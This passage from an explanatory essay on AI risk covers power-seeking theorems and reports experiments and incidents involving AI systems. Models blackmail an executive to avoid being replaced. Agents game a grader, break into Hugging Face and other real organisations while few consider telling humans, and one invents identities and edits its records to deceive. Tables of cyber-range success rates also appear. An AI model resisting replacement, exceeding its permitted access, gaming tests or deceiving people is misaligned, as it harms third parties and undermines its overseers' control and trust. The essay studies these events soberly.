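The last term is tiny unless *c* is large. When *c* is 0.4, resisting and accepting shutdown are about equally likely to be best. An agent that people could seriously hurt would therefore resist shutdown much less often than one they could not hurt, even if both agents' goals were drawn in the same way.

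### Gallow on wanting and pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow argues against Bostrom that something can be useful to have without being worth the time and risk of pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to start by gathering resources, since that would delay the delivery.

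Gallow argues that anyone who says a superintelligence would face only small drawbacks in whatever it did is already assuming something about its desires, because a drawback is something an agent does not want. This works for drawbacks such as boredom or guilt. It is less convincing for the time and energy a task takes, which better planning and technology could reduce whatever the agent wanted.

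Gallow then assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. If the AI has only one decision to make, between two acts, it is as likely to prefer leaving a resource alone as taking it. If it has more than two acts to choose from, and its desires are drawn from a normal distribution, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts whose results are more certain. But Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring technology or intelligence makes the future more certain, and suspects that it often makes it less certain.

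Choices made in sequence produce two more biases. In many simple cases, the AI is more likely to keep its desires than to change them, because an agent with different desires might later choose something it does not want now. It also tends to choose whatever leaves it more choices later. Gallow's example is a game that offers one prize a day and ends when the AI takes one. If there are ten prizes and the AI values them at random, the first is the best a tenth of the time, so the AI passes it up nine times out of ten. The arithmetic is the same as in the shutdown case, and Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues on this point.

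They disagree about what it implies for people. Killing everyone might leave an AI with fewer decisions to make, because other agents tend to force decisions on it. A preference for more choices is also different from a preference for staying alive. Gallow imagines an AI that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which brings another choice if it survives. An AI with random desires will probably pull the trigger. The example is sound but unusual, because the safe option ends the AI's choices. When people try to switch an AI off, accepting shutdown ends its choices, so a preference for more choices favours resisting. Gallow's argument is therefore much stronger against the conclusion that an AI would exterminate people than against the conclusion that it would resist shutdown. Gallow also allows that an AI protecting its desires may be unlikely to let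 people shut it down to change them.

Some philosophers dispute even that bias. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals.

### Thorstad on how much power an agent would seek

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes a related objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Thorstad could use money for many goals but would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Most people seek some money and influence, few seek a great deal at others' expense, and hardly anyone wants permanent control over humanity. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power to that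 extreme degree, and Thorstad argues that the power-seeking theorems do not show this.

One of Thorstad's objections to Turner and colleagues' proof is that an AI's resistance to shutdown would not explain why it wanted to disempower people. It would explain only why people could not easily stop an AI that already wanted to do so. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent with more power is better able to achieve its goals, which could include saving the whales.

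Thorstad also shows how much the result depends on the number of end states of each kind. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can never leave. If shutdown in the ten-state case above becomes 81 separate dreams, each with its own independently drawn reward, there are 90 end states. The best is a dream 90 per cent of the time, so the same reasoning implies that the agent will usually enter Dreamland.

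If that conclusion is right, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is wrong, presumably because a sensible agent would see all the dreams as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents want. Defenders of the theorem can reply that real goals usually concern the outside world, where the differences between states matter to the agent. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about what AI systems will want, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need few assumptions of that kind.

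A further objection is that shuffling an agent's rewards does not show which values it is likely to have. Thorstad would rather help an old lady cross the road than rob her. Somebody could swap those two values on paper, but this does not mean that Thorstad nearly became a robber, because upbringing does not set people's values at random. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would make most of the shuffles rank a crime highest, but it would not make Thorstad any more dangerous. The same holds for an AI if training reliably shapes what it values.

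The main dispute is over whether training does so. Thorstad accepts that developers will probably build AI systems with somewhat wrong goals, but disaster takes a much larger error. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly, for example, would be misaligned but harmless. Russell's example of a larger error is an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours in order to run trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and it refused on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. The answer shows that the model could recognise the mistake, but it is weak evidence of how a model would behave with a real task and the means to complete it, which only tests of behaviour can show.

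### Tarsney's partial defence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replies to Gallow and to the earlier of Thorstad's papers, and defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. Tarsney represents an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events. The agent's strategy determines the probability of each possible outcome. One position gives the agent more power than another if it offers a wider range of these probabilities.

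An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more. If the position widens the agent's range of options in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept some risk to reach it. Gallow had warned that "power" can be defined so that its usefulness is trivially true. Tarsney concedes that the proofs of these claims are elementary but thinks they capture something real, since survival and information both tend to widen an agent's options.

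Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that in such cases, without some knowledge of an agent's goals, nobody can rank every pair of positions by power in a way that predicts which one the agent will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first position, because the second leaves a one-in-six chance of that disaster. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, where its chance of success is a half instead of a third.

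This difficulty largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying. In a world of many strong rivals, where no one could hope for that much control and seeking it was dangerous, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence would predict relatively little. On this view, there is less reason to expect a power grab from an AI with access to one utility, surrounded by people and other systems that can stop it, than from one that could take over every grid at once.

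When agents want different things and will not defer to one another, one agent's gain in power is at least partly another's loss. The exception is a case like Tarsney's imagined group of friends, who are so deferential that any of them could choose everybody's pizza. Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals or that alignment is hard, and so does not answer Thorstad's point about training. But Tarsney notes that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

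### Waste heat as a side effect

An AI could harm people by running a very large number of computers. The calculation below is an illustration and uses rounded figures.

People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts), and nearly all of it ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight and radiates about the same amount back to space. A body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so it has to warm up to get rid of extra heat. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The greenhouse effect keeps the ground about 33 degrees warmer than that, and the calculation assumes that this gap stays the same. If machines release *H* terawatts, the warming in degrees is then

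255 × [(1 + *H*/122,000)^¼ − 1].

| Energy use compared with today | Heat released (TW) | Warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 20 | 0.01 |
| 100 times | 2,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 20,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 times | 200,000 | 70 |

The true warming would probably be greater, because the calculation leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Even ten degrees would make large areas dangerously hot for anyone outdoors. Energy use growing at 2 per cent a year would take about 350 years to rise a thousandfold, but only ten years if machines built more machines and energy use doubled every year.

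Solar panels on the ground mostly collect sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so the heat figures apply to nuclear power, fossil fuels or energy beamed down from space. Computers might also come to waste far less energy. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay on using the Sun's mass and energy for computing, points to reversible computing, which could in principle run calculations without using up energy quickly. An AI might put its computers in space, where their heat would not warm the Earth, though enough of them could block the Earth's sunlight.

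### Whether people would be cheap to spare

If an AI could use the whole solar system, the Earth might be too small to matter. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost none of the energy.

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* replies with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury goods company LVMH. The same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77.18, and he will not send that sum to whoever asks for it. A request's small size is not a reason to grant it, and road builders indifferent to ants would not make even a cheap detour. The version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, makes the condition of indifference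 explicit by saying that the superintelligences in question "don't care about you".

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, questioned that condition in online discussions with Nate Soares of MIRI in 2023. He argued that people care slightly about weaker creatures and would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to what those creatures want. An AI shaped by human data might well acquire a similar slight concern. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times what reaches the Earth, so even that small a share might be enough to meet people's needs.

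Soares, who co-wrote the model with regions and resources, doubted that an AI would come to care about people in the right way, even slightly. Human kindness has a particular evolutionary history, and an AI might end up with a similar concern that something other than living people would satisfy better. For instance, it might value something that resembles human conversation and build machines that produce more of it per watt than people do. Arnault's giving fits both sides of the argument. His family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire, which shows that a rich man will give far more than $77 to something he cares about, but not that he will give $77 to a stranger who asks for it.

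Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, responding to several arguments about AI risk, draw a comparison with nation-states that is closer to Christiano's view. States seek power, yet they do not destroy every rival they could, partly because they may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people abroad. States also fear retaliation and lose trade when they go to war, so their restraint is not clear evidence that they care about those people.

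The two sides disagree about what training puts into an AI, so they can't settle the question by calculating how much sunlight an AI would give up to spare people. That share also depends on when the AI has to make the choice. An AI that already controlled the Sun's output would give up one part in two billion. An AI still confined to the Earth would be choosing between its own computers and hospitals on the same grid, and sparing people could mean giving up a large share of the power within its reach. It would then need to care about them far more than slightly, at least until it had built something better elsewhere.

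Needing few resources also does not protect people whom an AI regards as a threat. The AI may lose almost nothing by leaving them sunlight, but it could lose everything if they built a rival AI. An AI with slight concern for people might keep them alive but take away their laboratories, weapons and control of the grid.

### Conflict as a prisoner's dilemma

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, start from the danger that people and AI systems see in each other. They argue that under present law, people and AI systems with conflicting goals are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. People can switch off or retrain an AI, which has no legal protection. The AI can expect them to do so, and they can expect it to attack first.

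The numbers below illustrate the structure and are not from their article. In each cell, people's payoff comes first.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for people in both cases, and the AI faces the same payoffs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

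Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the rights that companies have: to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. An earlier version, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argues that protection from needless damage, such as some animals have, would do little, because it gives neither side much to lose by fighting. Contract and property rights would let people and AI systems make many small, profitable deals over a long period that a war would end.

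Suppose these deals add 4 to each side's payoff when both keep the peace. Mutual peace then gives each side 7, while attacking a peaceful partner still gives 5. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack as well, getting 1 instead of 0, so trade makes peace stable but not certain. Each side should keep the peace if it thinks the chance of an attack by the other is below two-thirds. Without trade, each side would do better to attack even if it were certain that the other would keep the peace.

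The proposal depends on courts that both sides have reason to obey. A court can make a company pay its AI supplier, and that may reassure an AI that doubts people's promises. It is harder to see how a court could restrain an AI able to take over the power stations and networks that the state relies on. The proposal also depends on the gains from trade lasting, and an AI has less to lose from war once its machines can do people's work more cheaply. By then it might not need to attack. If it could own property and make contracts, it could buy the power stations, and the sellers would have no legal right to take them back.

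## What AI systems have done to others while pursuing a goal

Theorems about random goals don't show how a trained model will treat people who get in its way. Researchers can test this by putting a model in that situation and observing what it does. Unplanned evidence also came in 2026, when several models broke into real organisations' computers during developers' tests of the models' hacking skills.

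Current models write out their reasoning as they work. When researchers report that a model "recognised" or "believed" something, they usually mean that the model wrote it in this reasoning, which may not fully explain why the model acted.

### Models in conflict with a fictional employer

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known experiment on motive, which Lynch, Wright and colleagues ran for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They tested 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email for a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, its instructions were to promote American competitiveness. It then read emails showing that the company was abandoning that aim, that an executive planned to replace the model at five that afternoon, and that he was having an affair.

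Most of the models used the affair to blackmail the executive, though nobody had told them to. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The threat of replacement was enough to prompt blackmail even when the company had not changed its aim. With neither a threat nor a change of aim, no model blackmailed anyone. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the automatic call to the emergency services.

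The models blackmailed the executive because of what he could do to them, so the harm was not collateral. The case is closer to an AI that removes people who might switch it off than to road builders clearing a site.

The researchers pointed out several weaknesses in their design. They had deliberately closed off most other ways for a model to reach its goal. They had put the affair and the replacement side by side in a short set of emails, which may have prompted the models to use everything they had read, as if it were a plot. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was in a test. This could mean that the model behaves worse when it thinks the stakes are real, in which case tests understate the danger. But the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, because the model's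 own statements determined which group each run fell into.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, criticised the wider field in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and attributed too many human traits to the animals. This criticism applies less to the blackmail rates, which come from repeated runs with a control, than to how they are interpreted. In passages of its study reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error, which the rates alone cannot establish. Anthropic also says there that it knew of no such case in the ordinary use of any company's models.

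### Whether good behaviour carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tried to correct misbehaviour in older Claude models by training them on situations like the ones in which it had occurred. The models then scored better on a test made up of fictional dilemmas, but separate audits of their behaviour showed no improvement.

Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked much better. Its misbehaviour fell to about zero in a test where the model itself faced a dilemma and had the chance to act. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Because the improvement appeared in situations unlike those in the training data, it gives some support to Thorstad's view that training can shape what an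 AI values.

Anthropic's own researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey set out the priorities of the team that studies the inner workings of the company's models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier result, because one method can generalize to one test even if most methods do not generalize to most situations.

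A score of about zero also doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a system that took 100,000 decisions a day would misbehave about 300 times a day. Researchers can also check good behaviour only in situations they can stage, which is a more serious difficulty for the argument about superintelligence. They can't safely give a model a real chance to take over a country's grid to see whether it declines.

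### Simulated attacks on networks and equipment

AISI measures how well models can break into computer systems by having them attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges, without human help.

| Simulated network | Reported in 2026 | Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: company network, 32 steps | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
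| Cooling Tower: industrial control system, 7 steps | April | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | None |
| | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: hardened company network | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Only Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, includes operational technology. When the earlier version of Mythos Preview failed there, AISI drew no firm conclusion about the model's industrial skills, because the model had got stuck among the ordinary office computers. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version succeeded three times, and notes that a later version of the same model can change the results without any new release.

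Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But an attacker who can keep trying does not need a high rate. At 30 per cent, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, provided that nobody notices the failures and blocks further attempts.

Zero Energy is a cyber range that represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, not a power station. It matters because AISI gave it stronger security than its earlier ranges and planted no route for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the two models' success as a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed the weakly defended company network. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports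 that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra.

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes how the consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on physical industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios, and in one case reached the control network from a foothold at its edge in just over 16 minutes. Because real machinery moved, this is stronger evidence than a purely simulated plant can give.

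Planning an attack on an unfamiliar plant proved harder for most models. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to produce complete attack plans, in 2,520 attempts overall. Three models succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of their attempts. Three others that Frenos also counted as frontier models succeeded in only 18 to 32 per cent. No model had to carry out its plan. Frenos did not name the models, so the results are hard for others to check.

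A working plant would be harder to attack than these test networks. In AISI's May ranges, the model started with a way into the network. The Decoder points out that the ranges also had no active defenders, no monitoring and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to respond. Zorz adds that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the network's own security features, that the network had no real users, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A utility may also have protective relays, one-way gateways and crews who can operate equipment by hand.

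However, real plants can be more fragile than simulated ones. Sabin says industrial controllers can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service. The tests measured whether models could reach a target. Loss of control in the strict sense requires a model to keep hold of a control system while engineers try to take it back, which the tests did not measure.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

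On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running the models on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Containment failed, and the models reached the internet and other organisations' systems.

The agents, which were separate running copies of the models, were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI first described them as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) later concluded that most of them had a slightly different aim, which was chiefly to learn how the test was scored. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research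 organisation.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from that set. Most of the agents had already cheated to find the answer they needed to submit, but they expected the grader to reject it because they had not obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's grader did not check how answers were obtained, so the information the agents attacked another company to get could not have raised their scores.

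The agents were meant to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Hugging Face was the main victim. According to Paubox, the company reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The models also used four accounts on four other services. The agents overloaded an internal OpenAI service, causing an outage on 4 July, but OpenAI says no customer data or product was affected.

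OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. An agent first left a message for others on 12 May, and an internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access later that month. The July outage led to a security investigation, but those leading it did not understand what the agents had been doing, and testing resumed. Agents first got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the company shut them out on 13 July. An alert at OpenAI prompted an investigation on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI staff linked the company's models to the break-in. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

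### Agents that refused and agents that went along

Some agents refused to take part, including one that wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and left. Another declined to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the risk, but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, a second agent objected that this would be manipulation, and the first dropped the idea.

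Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and other agents were taking part. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because of the harm to a real company, then resumed when another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. No agent reported the attack to a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records of agents' work and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

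The investigators had six working days and relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. They warn that these copies made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and might have misled the investigators, since the same model had taken part in the attack. The overall pattern is better supported than any single anecdote, because OpenAI's separate account also describes agents that saw the problem and continued.

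The agents' conduct fits instrumental convergence only in part. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group for any purpose. But agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help the others. One agent with a large budget left called the sacrifice "rational". An account of power-seeking that assumes a single agent protecting itself would not predict such sacrifices.

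OpenAI traces some of the behaviour to training. It had trained agents to work together in certain settings, and it believes they extended this to settings where communication was forbidden. Training also rewarded complex forms of cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the main model. In both cases, the systems applied the wrong lesson from training to new situations, in the same way that alignment researchers want them to extend good behaviour.

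Safeguards might have made a large difference. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that adding the instructions and software ordinarily used with ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company responsible made these estimates after it knew what to look for.

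### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. The six runs make up three incidents, each with a different victim and a different model.

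All the models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. The fictional target shared its name with a real company, and in four runs the model attacked the real one, taking credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of company data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on, twice on the grounds that the real company must be part of the exercise.

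Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that anyone could download. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials the model then took and used. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then dropped this objection, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

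The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It then identified the company as unrelated to the exercise and stopped without being told to.

The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July, so at least one had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two victims Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed either. Anthropic regards the events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models did their assigned task and mostly believed their targets were simulated. That is reasonable for most of what happened, but it does not excuse Opus 4.7, which stopped believing this and continued. The newest of the three models behaved best, but Anthropic cautions against reading much into a comparison of three models in three different situations.

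### An incident at the UK institute

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI tested seven models on a hacking challenge in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, spread over 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used piece of software. It researched the software's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI's investigation has found no resulting harm outside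 the test.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape in this case. It had also switched off filters against misuse, and an error in some of the instructions led agents to believe that they could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. Yet in some runs, agents went beyond it even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had not specifically forbidden deceiving people or using the open internet, but according to OpenAI, the instructions did name the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits.

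In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The term suits an agent that pursues what someone asked for by means that nobody wanted.

### How far the anthill comparison fits

In these small incidents, AI agents caused harm without evident malice. Nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face or deceive a software maintainer, and no published account describes an agent that wanted to hurt its victims. The victims had something useful to the agent, or the agent happened to come across them.

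In the detour inequality from the motorway example, *w* × *H* > *D*, an AI system can fail to avoid harm because it gives the harm too little weight, *w*, or because it misjudges the harm itself, *H*. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that they were harming a real company. Their task was impossible, so the honest course was to give up, and *D*, the loss from taking the detour, was the whole score they hoped for. They seem to have given the harm some weight, but too little, much like road builders who care slightly about ants. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 concluded that its targets did not exist. It put *H* at zero, so even a large *w* would not have stopped it. Better values alone would not correct this mistake, just as they would not correct that of road builders who flattened an anthill because they took it for a heap of soil.

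The inequality also assumes that each agent has a single value of *w*, fixed in advance. When copies of the same models faced the same opportunity at Hugging Face, most joined in but some refused. Other agents changed their minds after a message from a peer. In models like these, concern for others seems to depend heavily on the situation, so it is risky to assume that a model that behaves well in one setting will behave well in another.

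These findings may not apply directly to a power grid. Every task was a hacking task, so the models had already been told to attack something, while a model that balances supply and demand would start from a very different request. The developers had also reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. The incident rates cannot be combined into a general estimate, because Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 and AISI's ten in 122 came from different tasks with different rules about the internet.

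The models were not only following orders, though. The instructions for ExploitGym told agents to use one particular flaw and warned that other approaches would fail, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents discussed this limit at length while trying to get round it. People may also give a model an impossible task outside a laboratory. For example, a plant manager could ask an AI to cut costs by a fifth without reducing output when there is no legitimate way to do it.

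No essential service failed in any of these incidents, and people regained control each time, so none of them was a loss of control in the strict sense. OpenAI nevertheless calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Hugging Face needed two to three days to shut the agents out of its servers. Its customers could wait that long, but power grid operators might have far less time.

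## What past infrastructure failures show

Essential services have failed suddenly many times with no AI involved, and investigators have timed some of these failures to the second. Their findings help show whether people could correct a loss of control in time.

### Five failures and how long they lasted

The figures below for the 2003 North American blackout come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Those for the Iberian blackout come from ENTSO-E (2025), the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, and Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's transmission grid. The two US market regulators investigated the 2010 flash crash, a sudden plunge in share prices, and a US government alert of February 2016 describes the attack on Ukraine's grid. The main figures for the 2024 outage come from the companies involved,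 Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed Windows computers.

| Failure | Time to collapse | Affected | Time to recover | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 14 August 2003 | 7 minutes, after an hour of smaller failures | 50 million people | Up to 4 days in parts of the US; over a week of rolling blackouts in parts of Ontario | Distance, strong high-voltage lines, and the separation of the failing region from its neighbours |
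| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | 4½ minutes | Over 20,000 trades at wildly wrong prices | About 15 minutes | A 5-second automatic pause in trading |
| Attack on Ukraine's grid, 23 December 2015 | 30 minutes across three companies | About 225,000 customers | Several hours | Crews who worked the breakers by hand |
| CrowdStrike outage, 19 July 2024 | 78 minutes until the company withdrew the update | About 8.5 million computers | About 10 days for 99 per cent of machines | Withdrawal of the update; most computers did not use the product |
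| Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025 | 27 seconds | Mainland Spain and Portugal, about 55 million people | 12 hours in Portugal; 15 to 18 hours in Spain | Automatic disconnection from France, then help from neighbouring grids |

Portugal had its transmission grid back at 00:22 the morning after the Iberian blackout began, less than 12 hours after the collapse. Spain's followed at about 04:00, and by 07:00 Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95 per cent of demand. Some press accounts don't match this official record. Writing in UnHerd (2026), the broadcaster Timandra Harkness said that the blackout lasted "for days on end". The "several hours" in heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* is much closer.

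In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, the grid collapsed too quickly for anyone in a control room to diagnose the problem and fix it. ENTSO-E's chronology shows 27 seconds between the first disconnection, at 12:32:57, and complete collapse, at 12:33:24. Digital Substation, a trade publication, describes a cascade of about 90 seconds that ended at 12:33:29.

### Why a grid collapses in seconds

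A grid stores very little electricity, so generators have to produce what customers use from moment to moment. When supply falls short, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe, drops. The spinning mass of the machines, called inertia, slows the fall. Let *H* be the number of seconds for which the energy stored in that spinning mass could supply the grid's full output, and *p* the share of supply that is suddenly lost. The frequency starts to fall at a rate of

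50 × *p* / (2*H*) hertz per second.

Just before the blackout, Spain's grid had more than the 2 seconds of inertia that ENTSO-E recommends, according to Red Eléctrica. If a grid with exactly 2 seconds of inertia lost a tenth of its supply and had no help from neighbouring grids, its frequency would fall by 1.25 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 48 hertz, a dangerously low level, in 1.6 seconds. Operators therefore leave the first response to automatic equipment, which cuts off some customers to keep the rest supplied, a process called load shedding.

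Other automatic equipment can make a failure spread. The protective relays that disconnect faulty lines respond within a fraction of a second to high current and low voltage, the signs of a short circuit. A healthy but badly overloaded line can show the same signs. When a relay disconnects such a line, its power moves to other lines and overloads them.

On 14 August 2003, computer failures left operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, without working alarms from 14:14. From 15:05, the company lost three major lines after they touched trees it had not cut back. At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected another overloaded line, and by 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had gone offline. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that a cascade "cannot be stopped by human intervention once started".

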